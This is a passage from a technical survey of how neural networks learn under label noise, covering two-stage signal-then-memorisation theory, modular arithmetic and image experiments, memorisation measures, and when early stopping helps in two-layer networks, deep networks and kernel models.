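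Stage II ends at a step t*, when the training loss falls below a chosen threshold ε. This takes on the order of nm/(ηεσ²d) steps, up to logarithmic factors. At t* the network still fits every clean example. For a constant fraction of the mislabelled examples, the average noise coefficient now exceeds the average signal coefficient, and the network predicts the wrong labels they were given.

The convergence argument resembles the one for the cubic network, but Han and colleagues choose target weights that consist of the initial weights plus a multiple of the training noise vectors, with no signal component.

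The network can then reach a small loss only by fitting wrong labels. An example with a margin of zero or less has a loss of at least log 2 ≈ 0.69, so if the average loss is 0.01, at most 1.4% of examples can have such a margin. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the network must therefore fit at least 86% of the mislabelled examples. For an average loss below 0.69/n, it must fit all of them.

In Stage II, the signal coefficient γ can fall because the larger slopes of the mislabelled examples can now outweigh the clean majority. Han and colleagues argue that γ still stays positive. As it falls, clean margins shrink and mislabelled margins rise, which brings their slopes closer together. Because the clean examples are in the majority, they outweigh the mislabelled ones again before γ reaches zero.

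The theorem's statement assumes only that the flip rates are constant, but the proof of Stage I requires each rate to be at most 0.02·c/(1 + c). Since c is below one half, this is less than 0.7%, or about one wrong label in 150. The proof also requires n·SNR² to be above about 4, whereas the growth rates suggest that at p = 0.1 a value of 1.25 is enough for the network to initially assign mislabelled examples to their true class.

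The two halves of the proof also describe different moments in training. The first half sets a constant in the definition of T₁ to 1/31, at which point the noise coefficients are well below 0.1 and the margins are small. "Fitting" a clean example then means only that its margin has the right sign. The second half sets the same constant to 2.1, so that the noise coefficients are at least 2 in the filters that store an example, but the conditions of the first half can't hold for that value. Training turns from signal to memorisation between these two moments, where the theorem bounds the coefficients but doesn't show how they change.

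### The simulation and the CIFAR-10 experiment

Han and colleagues simulated 100 training examples with d = 2,000, σ = 1, ‖μ‖ = 20 and a 10% chance of a flipped label. They trained the two-layer network for 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. These values make n·SNR² = 20, as in the table of coefficients above. The flip rate and the dimension are both outside the range of the theorem, the dimension because it is below n² = 10,000.

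Training showed two clear stages. At first, the largest γ in any filter was well above the largest noise coefficient, and accuracy on the mislabelled examples, measured against their given labels, dropped to zero. Later, the noise coefficients of the mislabelled examples overtook γ, and accuracy on those examples gradually rose. In a second run, without flipped labels, γ stayed ahead throughout and training accuracy stayed high. Further runs varied the signal strength and the flip rate.

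According to the equations above, the largest ρ should overtake γ after about 40% of the time the network takes to start predicting the wrong labels. It does so early because only about half of the filters store a given example's noise, so the largest ρ in a single filter is roughly twice the average that enters the margin.

The paper also runs a more realistic test, training a VGG network, a standard deep image classifier, on the first two classes of CIFAR-10, aeroplanes and cars. Each training label had a 20% chance of being flipped. Accuracy on the mislabelled images again fell at first and then rose to 100%, and the same pattern appeared at other flip rates. The VGG network was trained by stochastic gradient descent and is much deeper than the small network in the proof, so the pattern isn't limited to that small network.

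Han and colleagues also applied SHAP, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to a prediction, to some mislabelled images. After 1 and 41 passes through the data, the important pixels traced the wings of aeroplanes and the outlines of cars. After 81 and 121 passes they were scattered, and some lay in the background. This is consistent with the network moving from shared features to the details of single images, but a few pictures chosen for display are weak evidence, and scattered attributions are hard to interpret.

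### Does the second stage harm predictions on new data?

According to the plain-language summary of *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, a network that trains for too long memorises noise and generalises worse. The theorem supports this by showing that, at t*, the test error is at least half the smaller of the two flip rates, or at least 5% when 10% of labels are flipped in each class. This error is measured against the true classes, so a perfect classifier would have zero error.

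The bound depends on an unusual choice of test data, in which each example's noise patch is the noise patch of a randomly chosen training example plus fresh Gaussian noise. Half of the training examples are cats and a tenth of those have the wrong label, so one training example in twenty is a cat labelled "dog". If a new cat receives the noise patch of such an example, the "dog" filters respond to it with ρ, and the "cat" filters respond to the signal with γ. The network has memorised the wrong label, so ρ exceeds γ and the network classifies the new cat as a dog. This happens for 5% of new cats, which gives the bound.

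The paper makes this choice because real data contain spurious features, which occur in both training and test images but have no causal link to the class. In the example of cats and dogs, this would mean that the radiator in a mislabelled training photograph reappeared, identical down to the image grain, in a test photograph of a different cat. That can happen if the test set contains near-duplicates or photographs of the same rooms. The bound doesn't apply in the usual setting, where test noise is independent of training noise.

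Test data of this kind can make memorisation harmful even when every label is correct. In that case, the equations above give γ = n·SNR²·ρ. A new cat with the noise patch of a training dog gives an output of about γ − ρ, which is negative if n·SNR² is below 1. Half of all new animals receive a patch from the other class, so the error would be near 50%. This explains why the paper's theorem for correct labels guarantees a small test error only when n·SNR² exceeds some constant.

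The same network should do well on data with fresh noise. The criterion for ReLU networks, n·d·SNR⁴, equals (n·SNR²)²·d/n. Han and colleagues require d to exceed n², so the criterion must be large whenever n·SNR² has constant order. In their simulation the criterion is 8,000. The theorem of Kou and colleagues doesn't formally cover a signal this strong, but the linear result of Hashimoto and colleagues does for the maximum-margin classifier. The remaining error depends on p·n/d, which is 0.005 here.

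A direct estimate gives the same result. Late in training, γ is 0.76 times the common margin, while a filter's response to a new noise patch is typically about 0.14 times that margin, even though the filter has memorised several wrong labels. Averaging over the filters reduces the noise response further, so the signal should determine the prediction on almost every new example.

The 20-example simulation by Kou and colleagues, described earlier, showed memorisation without measurable harm on fresh test data. Its n·SNR² of 5 is on the scale that Han and colleagues study, but only about two of its examples were mislabelled.

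In the VGG experiment, the network trained on flipped labels had lower accuracy on ordinary test images throughout training than the one trained on correct labels. That gap reflects both memorisation and the slower signal learning that wrong labels cause. Only the drop from a network's own best test accuracy isolates the second stage. The theorem's mechanism, in which a training noise patch reappears in the test data, may contribute to such a drop on real images, but the experiment doesn't test for it.

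### Weak signals, where there is no turn

The two-stage result and the theorem of Kou and colleagues use the same network and almost the same data, but they describe different courses of training because the size of n·SNR² differs between them. The table compares the two regimes.

| | Kou and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| n·SNR² | small | constant order, above about 4 in the proof |
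| What dominates a training margin | noise, throughout | signal at first, noise later |
| Signal coefficient γ | always increases | increases at first, may fall later |
| Slopes of different examples | within a constant factor of each other | can differ widely |
| Mislabelled examples early on | the network moves towards their given labels | the network predicts their true classes |
| Noise in the test data | fresh | copied from training examples, plus fresh noise |

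When n·SNR² is small, the network fits clean and mislabelled examples at similar speeds, so Kou and colleagues cannot derive a separate stage in which it fits the clean examples first.

The boundary between the two regimes is at n·SNR² of about 1/(1 − 2p), where p is the share of wrong labels, so it rises as more labels are wrong. At n·SNR² = 4, the network would fit the correctly labelled examples first if 10% or 30% of the labels were wrong, but at 45% it would start fitting the wrong labels from its first steps.

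## Are mislabelled examples always fitted last?

Mislabelled examples are not always fitted last. Image networks trained on randomly flipped labels usually fit the clean examples first, as the two-stage theorem predicts, but they also fit some mislabelled images early. Two-layer networks trained on modular arithmetic fit wrong labels slightly before right ones, probably because clean arithmetic examples share no feature that would let learning one help the network fit the others at the start of training.

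### The clean-first order in image networks

The early evidence was indirect because it did not measure clean and mislabelled training images separately. In 2017, Arpit and colleagues gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy became high. They also measured the share of validation images so close to a decision boundary that an imperceptible change to the pixels could alter the predicted class. This share rose sharply as the network began to fit the random labels, so fitting them took a more complicated boundary.

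In the 2020 ResNet-34 experiment mentioned earlier, with 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped, Liu and colleagues sorted the network's predictions on mislabelled images into the true class, the given wrong label and any other class. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of these images, before it memorised their wrong labels.

More recently, *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* measured how long networks take to fit mislabelled MNIST digits. The networks had two hidden layers of 512 units and trained on batches of 256 images, with ten runs at each noise rate. The table shows how many epochs (passes through the data) the networks took to predict the given wrong label for 10%, 50% and 90% of the mislabelled digits.

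| Share of wrong labels | 10% memorised | 50% memorised | 90% memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 epochs | 18 epochs | 44 epochs |
| 40% | 12 epochs | 20 epochs | 45 epochs |
| 60% | 12 epochs | 21 epochs | 50 epochs |
| 80% | 10 epochs | 23 epochs | 72 epochs |

Memorisation began at about the same time whether 20% or 80% of the labels were wrong, but it took longer to finish when more were wrong. With 80% wrong labels, around epoch 16, the network gave 36% of the mislabelled digits a class that was neither the true class nor the wrong label, so it didn't switch straight from one to the other.

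Some examples depart from these averages. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples* that image networks fit some wrong labels early in training, and that these examples harm accuracy more than other mislabelled ones. From the start, the network's internal features place them closer to the centre of the wrong class than to the centre of their true class. For example, a cat that looks like a dog and is labelled "dog" would have a signal that agrees with its wrong label, so correctly labelled dogs would help the network fit it.

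### Wrong labels first in modular arithmetic

In modular arithmetic, the reversal affects mislabelled examples as a group. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (May 2026) trained networks to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. A random half of the 12,769 possible pairs formed the training set. A chosen share of the training pairs, up to 80%, received a wrong answer drawn uniformly at random from the other 112. The networks had one hidden layer of 17 to 4,097 ReLU units, and every training step used all the training pairs (full-batch training).

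Accuracy on the mislabelled pairs, measured against their wrong answers, rose before accuracy on the clean pairs. This happened in networks too small to fit every label and in networks large enough to fit them all, and with the optimisers Adam, AdamW and Muon. Plain gradient descent showed the same order but learned very slowly. The paper describes the two learning speeds as "not drastically different", though the gap was larger when fewer labels were wrong.

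The clean pairs' early rise in accuracy is mostly memorisation too. The networks quickly reached 100% training accuracy, but their accuracy on unseen pairs improved substantially only much later, a delayed jump in generalisation called grokking. The networks therefore memorised wrong answers slightly faster than right ones before they had learned to add. In the image experiments, by contrast, the network fits clean examples early because it has already found features that work on new images.

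### Why the orders differ

The paper's explanation starts from how much one small training step reduces the loss on an average example in each group. Let g_c and g_m be the average gradients of the clean and the mislabelled examples, and N_c and N_m the sizes of the groups. Up to the step size, the reductions are

clean: N_c·‖g_c‖² + N_m·⟨g_c, g_m⟩

mislabelled: N_m·‖g_m‖² + N_c·⟨g_c, g_m⟩

Both reductions were positive, although the inner product ⟨g_c, g_m⟩ was negative at the start. The paper argues that each mislabelled example can receive a larger push than a clean one when the mislabelled group is small.

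But these formulas put a small group at a disadvantage. The conflict term is multiplied by the size of the other group, so it slows the fitting of a mislabelled example more than that of a clean one whenever clean examples are the majority. If all single-example gradients were equally long and perpendicular to one another, N·‖g‖² would equal the squared length of one such gradient for both groups. For mislabelled examples to be fitted faster, the clean gradients must partly cancel one another, or the mislabelled ones must reinforce one another or be longer.

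The structure of modular addition tends to make the clean gradients cancel. A rough calculation, not a published result, illustrates this by replacing the network with a simpler model that scores each possible answer by adding a contribution from the first number and one from the second. All answers start equally likely. In the first step, a training pair raises the score that each of its numbers gives to its label by one unit, and lowers the scores that they give to all 113 answers by 1/113 of a unit.

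The clean pair 5 + 9 = 14, for example, is the only one that starts with 5 and sums to 14. Every other clean pair that starts with 5 lowers the score that 5 gives to 14 by 1/113. With 30% wrong labels, the training set contains about 39 such pairs, which together lower the score by 0.35. The net push towards the right answer is about 0.64.

Now suppose that 5 + 9 has the wrong label 60. The only pair starting with 5 that sums to 60 is 5 + 55, which is in the training set with its correct label 35% of the time. When it is, it raises the score that 5 gives to 60 by one unit. On average this cancels the reduction of 0.35 from the other clean pairs, so the push towards the wrong label is about 0.99.

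The calculation also reproduces the experimental finding that the mislabelled pairs' lead is largest when few labels are wrong. The push on a clean pair rises from about 0.52 when 5% of labels are wrong to 0.89 when 80% are wrong, while the push on a mislabelled pair stays at 0.99.

Fitting one clean photograph of a cat helps the network fit others. In modular addition, however, two different clean sums that share a number never share a label, so fitting one slightly hinders fitting the other. The filters in the two-patch model start responding to the signal at the first training step. In modular addition, neither number alone gives any information about the answer, so the network can use the rule only after it has built features that combine the two.

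A weak signal alone would not reverse the order, because even with no signal the two-patch margins γ + ρ (clean) and ρ − γ (mislabelled) would only tie. Mislabelled examples can be fitted first only if the clean ones interfere with one another, which the two-patch model doesn't allow as long as clean examples are the majority.

The calculation is incomplete because a ReLU network doesn't simply add separate contributions from the two numbers. The calculation also predicts that the average gradients of the two groups are nearly perpendicular, but in the experiments they partly conflicted.

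Full-batch training is another possible cause of the reversal. The paper suggests that full-batch training applies the same push towards every wrong label at each step, and that small batches would weaken or remove the reversal. That may be true for arithmetic, but full-batch training doesn't reverse the order by itself. The simulation in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* also used full-batch gradient descent, and its network fitted the clean examples first. Training the arithmetic networks in small batches would show how much of the reversal comes from the data.

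### The MNIST figures and the level of chance

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* also reports the reversed order for handwritten digits, which do share features within a class. The experiment used a three-layer network and MNIST, with random wrong labels on 5% or 20% of the training images. After one full-batch step, accuracy was higher on the mislabelled digits than on the clean ones, but after two steps it was much higher on the clean digits.

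These figures probably don't show any memorisation, because a network that has memorised nothing still matches some wrong labels by chance. If wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine digits, a network whose errors are unrelated to the label changes will match a wrong label in one ninth of the cases where it misses the true class. The last column of the table gives this chance level, calculated from the accuracy on clean digits.

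| Wrong labels | Step | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on mislabelled digits | Chance level for mislabelled digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2.86% | 10.87% | 10.79% |
| 5% | 2 | 46.29% | 6.47% | 5.97% |
| 20% | 1 | 2.89% | 10.75% | 10.79% |
| 20% | 2 | 48.09% | 5.71% | 5.77% |

All four results are close to chance. The largest difference, half a percentage point, is about what random variation among 3,000 mislabelled digits would produce. The first step did push accuracy on the true classes well below the 10% that guessing would give. Chance matches are less of a concern in modular arithmetic, where they are below 1% because there are 113 possible answers. The evidence for the reversed order therefore comes only from arithmetic.

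### Newer measures of memorisation

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* measures memorisation by how much the network's prediction reveals about an example's given label once the true class is known, as a fraction of the most it could reveal. A measure of memorisation should be zero when nothing has been memorised, and this one is zero when the predictions don't depend on which labels were changed, apart from a small upward bias in finite samples.

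At the end of training on MNIST, the information measure was between 0.86 and 0.94 on the training digits and at most 0.031 on test digits with wrong labels drawn after training. It rose and fell almost exactly in step with the count of memorised labels, so it usually adds little. It is useful when the count has a high chance level. In one experiment, for example, 40% of the digits were labelled as the next digit up. After one epoch, the network predicted the wrong label for 21% of these, but the chance level was 19% and the information measure was 0.003. The network was confusing neighbouring digits whether or not their own labels were wrong, so the 21% was little evidence of early memorisation.

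*Fisher Rank Inflation* (July 2026) tracks memorisation through the gradients instead. It takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights for each training image, and calculates the effective number of directions these gradients spread over. In the two-patch model, memorisation needs a separate direction for every example, so this number should grow as a network starts to memorise.

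In a ResNet-18 trained on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, the number rose while the network was fitting wrong labels and fell once it had fitted them. Its peak was 28.9 with correct labels, 62.7 with 20% wrong labels and 97.1 with 60%. At their peak, the gradients of mislabelled images were spread over about twice as many directions as those of clean images.

The study removed images one at a time to find out which ones caused the spread. With half of the labels wrong, 95% of the 100 images that contributed most were mislabelled. In a vision transformer, the share was only 69%. Correctly labelled images with a high loss contributed almost nothing, so the measure doesn't just pick out difficult images. The result also holds for human errors. In one data set, annotators had mislabelled 40% of the images, and these made up 94% of the top 100 contributors.

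The measure is less useful for deciding whether a particular image is mislabelled. It ranked a mislabelled image above a clean one 60% to 81% of the time, depending on the network and data, and simpler scores based on the loss sometimes did better. The measure also can't show which group the network fits first, because it describes how spread out the gradients are rather than how quickly the loss falls.

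### Rules hidden behind memorised labels

A network that has memorised wrong labels may also have learned the rule, even when its output is often wrong. Researchers can check this in modular addition because the known solution has a simple form. Each hidden unit has three lists of weights, one for the possible first numbers, one for the second numbers and one for the answers. In the solution, a unit's three lists follow cosine waves of the same frequency, and the phase (horizontal shift) of the answer wave is the sum of the other two.

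*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* uses this structure to filter the weights. For each hidden unit, the filter finds the strongest frequency in the answer weights, keeps that frequency in all three lists and deletes the rest. In networks trained with 80% wrong labels, the filtered part reached near-perfect accuracy on unseen pairs. The deleted part still fitted many of the wrong labels but was of little use on new pairs.

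The filter forces the weights into waves but does not choose their phases. The phases in the trained networks approximately satisfied the required sum, so the networks had learned the rule themselves rather than getting it from the filter. Applying the filter to another task requires knowing what form that task's solution takes.

A similar filter, which kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in a transformer's output layer, had a smaller effect. It reduced accuracy on mislabelled pairs from 100% to 36.8% and raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8%.

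It is less clear whether particular units hold the rule. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained two-layer networks with a squared activation on addition modulo 97, with 35% of the labels randomised. The networks memorised the wrong labels and still answered unseen pairs almost perfectly. Some hidden units had wave-like weights, and removing the others reduced accuracy on the mislabelled pairs but not on the clean or unseen ones. In the ReLU networks of the 2026 study, removing units improved test accuracy much less than filtering frequencies did, which suggests that the same units hold both the rule and the memorised labels.

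Doshi and colleagues also found that a network can discard wrong labels it has memorised. With a penalty on large weights, the network first fitted all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and learned to add. Near the end, its training accuracy fell abruptly from 100% to about 65%, because it began to give the true answers for the mislabelled pairs.

Image networks also retain more information about the true classes than their output shows. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) trained seven combinations of network and image data set with up to 100% of the labels randomised. Throughout training, they tested how well the outputs of each layer separated the true classes. One of their tests represents each class by a single direction, calculated from the layer's outputs for all training images given that label.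 It then assigns a new image to the class whose direction is closest.

For most networks, the accuracy of these tests rose early with the network's own accuracy on new images. After the peak, the network's accuracy fell steeply, while the tests' accuracy on the best layers fell less and levelled off higher, probably because a direction calculated from thousands of images averages out random wrong labels. A standard linear classifier trained on the same layers to fit the given labels usually did worse.

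Ketha and Ramaswamy then replaced the weights of the network's last layer with the class directions. In most cases this improved accuracy on new images without further training, so the network could use the information with only its last layer changed. In image networks, then, the hidden ability is mostly left over from the early phase of training, whereas in modular arithmetic the rule appears after memorisation.

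Some of the hidden accuracy does not come from training. In untrained networks, a related test that uses several directions per class had accuracy well above chance. In the first layers of an untrained ResNet-18, with many labels randomised, its accuracy was higher than the best the trained network reached at any point. These layers have 16,384 outputs and may preserve differences between classes that are present in the pixels. ResNet-18 was also the main exception to the improvement from weight replacement, which often made it worse when few labels were wrong.

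## Does fitting wrong labels have to reduce accuracy, and when does early stopping help?

Fitting wrong labels reduces accuracy on new data only when storing those labels also changes the network's predictions on new inputs. In that case, early stopping (ending training before the network fits every label) helps, provided that the network learned the signal before it memorised the wrong labels. Theories of two-layer networks predict this late drop in accuracy. But Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, found that large, deep image networks reached their best test accuracy only after fitting every random label.

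### A guarantee for stopping after the first stage

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* proves that with early stopping at T₁, while signal learning still exceeds noise memorisation, its two-layer ReLU network has a test error of at most exp(−d/(C′n)) for some constant C′. Because d must exceed n², this bound shrinks quickly as the training set grows.

Each test example reuses the noise patch of a training example, with fresh noise added. At T₁, γ exceeds every ρ, so the reused patch cannot reverse the prediction. The signal also outweighs the response to the fresh noise by a factor of order √(d/n), which gives the bound of about exp(−d/n) on the error probability, up to constants in the exponent.

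Stopping early is therefore provably better than continuing to train, because the fully trained network misclassifies new examples that contain the same noise as mislabelled training examples. If new examples contain only fresh noise, this harm should nearly disappear, so early stopping should help little.

### Sorting examples by their loss

At T₁, every clean example has a loss of at most log 2 ≈ 0.69, and every mislabelled one has a loss of at least log 2. The loss equals log 2 when the margin is zero, so the network predicts the given label for examples below this cut-off and a different label for those above it.

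Sample selection uses this difference. It trains the network for a while, then continues training only on the examples with a small loss. The mislabelled examples no longer counteract signal learning, and the network no longer has to memorise them.

Timing matters here too. The table converts the margins calculated earlier for p = 0.1 and n·SNR² = 20 into losses. Time runs from the start of training until the network begins to predict the wrong labels.

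| Time elapsed | Loss, clean | Loss, mislabelled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.29 | 1.24 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.14 | 1.54 | 1.40 |
| 54% | 0.09 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| 100% | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The gap is widest early on and has halved by the time the first predictions flip. In real data, losses also vary within each group, so a narrow gap leads to sorting errors.

The guarantee covers only random label flips, and Han and colleagues list errors that depend on the input as an open problem. Yuan and colleagues found that the wrong labels a network fits early are the most harmful, and sample selection would keep them because their loss is small from the start. In modular arithmetic, where networks fit wrong labels slightly before right ones, the small-loss rule would start by selecting mislabelled examples.

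### Finding the stopping time by validation

Nobody can calculate T₁ for a real data set, because it depends on the signal strength, the input noise and the details of training. Han and colleagues instead suggest the common practice of keeping the weights from the point in training when accuracy on held-out validation examples peaks.

If the held-out labels are also wrong at random at rate p, the measured error is p + (1 − 2p)·e, where e is the error on the true classes. Measured accuracy therefore peaks at the same point in training, but the peak is harder to see. Suppose overtraining makes a network misclassify 10 more out of 1,000 validation images. With 10% wrong labels, the number of matches with the given labels falls by 8, give or take 2. With 40% wrong labels, it falls by 2, give or take 3, which is indistinguishable from chance.

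### Late overfitting in large two-layer networks

A different theory also favours early stopping, this time with test data that share nothing with the training set except the rule. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, study a network with m hidden units,

f(x) = (1/m) · Σᵢ aᵢ · φ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩)

Training changes both the first-layer weights wᵢ, which keep length 1, and the second-layer weights aᵢ. The inputs are Gaussian vectors with d entries. Each target is a numerical function of the input's component along one hidden direction, plus a random error. Label noise here means this error, not a flipped class. The number of examples n grows in proportion to m·d, so the number of examples per weight stays fixed.

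If the second-layer weights start small, training passes through three regimes:

1. In a time that does not depend on m, the network learns the hidden direction. Training and test error fall together.
2. Until a time of order m, the training error falls slowly and the test error stays roughly constant.
3. After that, the training error falls to zero and the test error rises. The first-layer weights lose most of their alignment with the hidden direction, which Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning.

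The delay comes from the second-layer weights aᵢ. An older theorem bounds how well such a network can fit pure noise by the average size of the aᵢ times √(d/n), up to a constant. With a fixed number of examples per weight, √(d/n) shrinks like 1/√m, so the aᵢ must grow to order √m before the network can interpolate. At first they grow at a rate of only about 1/m. Larger networks therefore start to overfit later, and the best time to stop is the end of the first regime.

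If the second-layer weights already have order √m at the start, the network skips some or all of the feature learning. Its test error is then poor throughout training, so early stopping cannot help. The same holds for the memorising cubic network of Cao and colleagues.

Montanari and Urbani prove only two parts of this account, that the gap between training and test error stays small for times well below m^(1/4) and that their equations describe the earliest part of training. The rest relies on an approximation that replaces the network's errors on the training examples with Gaussian random functions of the weights, and on numerical solutions of the resulting equations. Simulations of real two-layer networks with d = 200 agreed well with these solutions.

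### Cats, dogs and randomly labelled automobiles

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová tested whether late harm also occurs in deeper networks. Their training set contained 7,000 CIFAR-10 photographs: 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, and 1,400 automobiles, each labelled "cat" or "dog" by a coin toss. A network can fit the automobile labels only by memorising them, because they are random. They measured test error on 2,000 new cats and dogs, and memorisation error as the share of training automobiles whose label the network did not reproduce.

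The experiments compared six kinds of network, each at three sizes, with about 1, 10 and 100 trained parameters per image. In the simplest, the convolutional layers kept their random starting weights and only the output layer was trained. The others were fully trained convolutional networks with two, four and six layers, and two residual networks with nominal depths of 16 and 28. The fully trained networks were trained for 1,500 passes through the data with a squared-error loss, and each curve is an average over 28 to 30 random starts.

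The network with frozen features and the smaller or shallower trained networks behaved as the theories above predict. Their test error fell and then rose again as they fitted the automobiles. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error after fitting every automobile, and it hardly rose afterwards.

Classifying every automobile as labelled does not require zero loss. The squared error was still positive and falling after 1,500 passes, so the experiment does not reach full interpolation in the sense of the kernel theory described below. In principle, test error could still rise with more training.

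The automobiles also make the task easier in one respect because, unlike mislabelled cats, they have no cat or dog features that conflict with their labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with 1,400 randomly labelled cats and dogs in place of the automobiles. About half of those labels are right by chance, so roughly 10% of the whole training set was mislabelled. With 10 or 100 parameters per image, the deeper networks again reached their lowest average test error after fitting all the random labels. Some of them then got visibly worse, though less so than the frozen and two-layer networks.

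Further controls varied the training method and the data:

| What changed | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | logistic loss, random crops and flips, a falling learning rate; five networks with about 2.7 million parameters | test error levelled off after the network had fitted all automobiles |
| Optimiser | half the learning rate, larger batches, no momentum, or Adam | the rise from lowest to final test error was smaller in the larger deep networks |
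| Training set size | 1,536 to 9,216 images | test error ended close to its lowest value |
| Batch size | 128 to 1,024 images | same |
| Share of automobiles | up to 80% | same |

The test error settled at very different levels across these conditions. The controls show that fitting the random labels did little further damage. Including randomly labelled examples can still do harm, because at a fixed training set size each automobile replaces a useful cat or dog.

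The evidence covers two-class tasks with at most 9,216 images. In experiments by Arpit and colleagues and by Ketha and Ramaswamy, which had wrong labels throughout the training set, accuracy on new images instead usually peaked early and then fell. The two sets of results are compatible because, in the two-class tasks, every cat and dog in the training set kept its correct label, even with 80% automobiles. The control that did label cats and dogs randomly used at most 20% random labels. It is still unknown whether large, deep networks also avoid a late drop in accuracy when half of the cats have random labels.

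### A model with one rule and many stored labels

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová studied an exactly solvable case to find out whether interpolation can ever be the best place to stop. They used artificial data from *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026). Each input x is a random vector with d entries, and its label is the sign of ⟨w*, x⟩, where the hidden vector w* defines the rule. A fixed share 2p of the examples, the "facts", instead get labels chosen by coin toss. Half of these are right by chance, so a share p of all labels is wrong. The number of examples n grows in proportion to d.

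This task is harder than the two-patch one because many inputs lie close to the boundary between the classes. With 10% random labels and about 2.2 examples per dimension, even the best possible method misclassifies 20% of new inputs.

The learner is a kernel method. It predicts

f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ · k(xᵢ, x)

where k measures the similarity of two inputs, and training adjusts only the weights cᵢ, by gradient descent in very small steps on the squared error. This also describes a very wide network in the lazy regime.

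Suppose that k depends only on the overlap u = ⟨x, x′⟩/d. Two different random inputs have an overlap of about 1/√d, which is so close to zero that k follows a straight line there. An input's overlap with itself is 1, far from that line. The table of similarities between the training examples therefore behaves like

K = R·C + S·I

with R = k′(0) and S = k(1) − k(0) − k′(0). C contains the overlaps between training inputs, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

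The component R·C connects different examples, so it can learn the shared rule. The component S·I connects each example only to itself. It can store an individual label without affecting other predictions, because a new input never has an overlap of 1 with a training example.

The linear model x = yμ + ξ has the same structure. The inner product of training inputs i and j is roughly yᵢyⱼ‖μ‖², plus σ²d if i = j. Long, nearly perpendicular noise vectors thus have the same effect as S·I.

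### The boundary between stopping and interpolating

Only the ratio κ = S/R matters for whether early stopping helps. (The paper uses an angle whose tangent is 1/√κ.) Boncoraglio and Zdeborová derive the critical value

κ_c = π/(2(1 − 2p)²) − 1

| | κ below κ_c | κ = κ_c | κ above κ_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the paper | rule-dominated | optimal | fact-dominated |
| Test error during training | falls, then rises | falls until interpolation | falls until interpolation |
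| Best time to stop | before interpolation | at interpolation | at interpolation |
| Lowest error of this kernel | above the minimum over all kernels | equal to that minimum | above that minimum |

If we fit the labels with a straight-line function of ⟨w*, x⟩, the fit explains a share (2/π)(1 − 2p)² of their variance, and the rest acts as noise. The boundary κ_c is the ratio of this noise to the explained part. It is 0.57 with no wrong labels, 1.45 with 10% and 8.8 with 30%. It is above zero even with no wrong labels because a straight line cannot fit a sign exactly.

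In a direction where the training inputs vary by an amount s (an eigenvalue of C), the fully trained predictor recovers a fraction s/(s + κ) of the rule's component. The storage component therefore shrinks the prediction most in directions where the inputs vary least, as a penalty on large weights would. The ideal fraction is s/(s + κ_c), which a kernel with κ = κ_c reaches exactly at interpolation.

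When κ is below κ_c, the shrinkage is too weak. Gradient descent fits the weak directions last, and these carry the most noise relative to the signal, so the last part of training does harm. Stopping early multiplies the fraction in each direction by 1 − exp(−Rt(s + κ)), where t is the training time, which leaves the weak directions partly unfitted. This helps, but no stopping time gives the ideal fraction in all directions. A penalty of strength R(κ_c − κ) on large weights does give it, but the model then no longer fits the training labels exactly. When κ is above κ_c, the shrinkage is already too strong, and stopping early would add to it.

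More wrong labels raise κ_c, so more kernels benefit from early stopping. The values in Farné and colleagues' paper give a κ of about 0.36 for an infinitely wide ReLU network with random, frozen features. This is below κ_c even without wrong labels, so such a network always benefits from early stopping. The frozen-feature network in the automobile experiment also got worse late in training, although real photographs do not satisfy the theory's assumptions.

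The number of examples per dimension and the size of the initial weights change how much early stopping helps, but they don't move the boundary. For a kernel with κ = 1.89, for example, stopping helps once more than 13% of the labels are wrong, but the contours in the paper mark gains of only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

Simulations with a full nonlinear kernel in up to 4,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves. The result also holds when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, as long as the rule's direction is unrelated to the directions of largest variation. If the rule follows those directions, which seems plausible for photographs, the boundary may shift.

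### Harmless interpolation and optimal interpolation

Early stopping can help even when overfitting is benign, because its benefit depends on how the final test error compares with the same network's error earlier in training, not with the best possible error. For example, stopping a fact-dominated kernel early never helps, yet its final predictions are worse than those of a better-balanced kernel. When test error stays flat after memorisation, as in the deep networks, the last part of training did no harm, but another network or a penalty on the weights might still do better.

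The stronger claim, that interpolation is the best choice, does not hold for every loss. Farné and colleagues replaced the squared error with the hinge loss, which is zero for examples whose margin exceeds 1. In their numerical solutions, no kernel that fitted all the random labels reached the lowest test error available with a well-chosen penalty.

The answer also depends on which methods are compared. In the example with 10% random labels, the best kernel with squared error misclassifies 20.84% of new inputs, while the best possible method misclassifies 20.08%. The relative gap grows with more data, because the kernel's error falls in proportion to √(d/n) and the optimal error in proportion to d/n.

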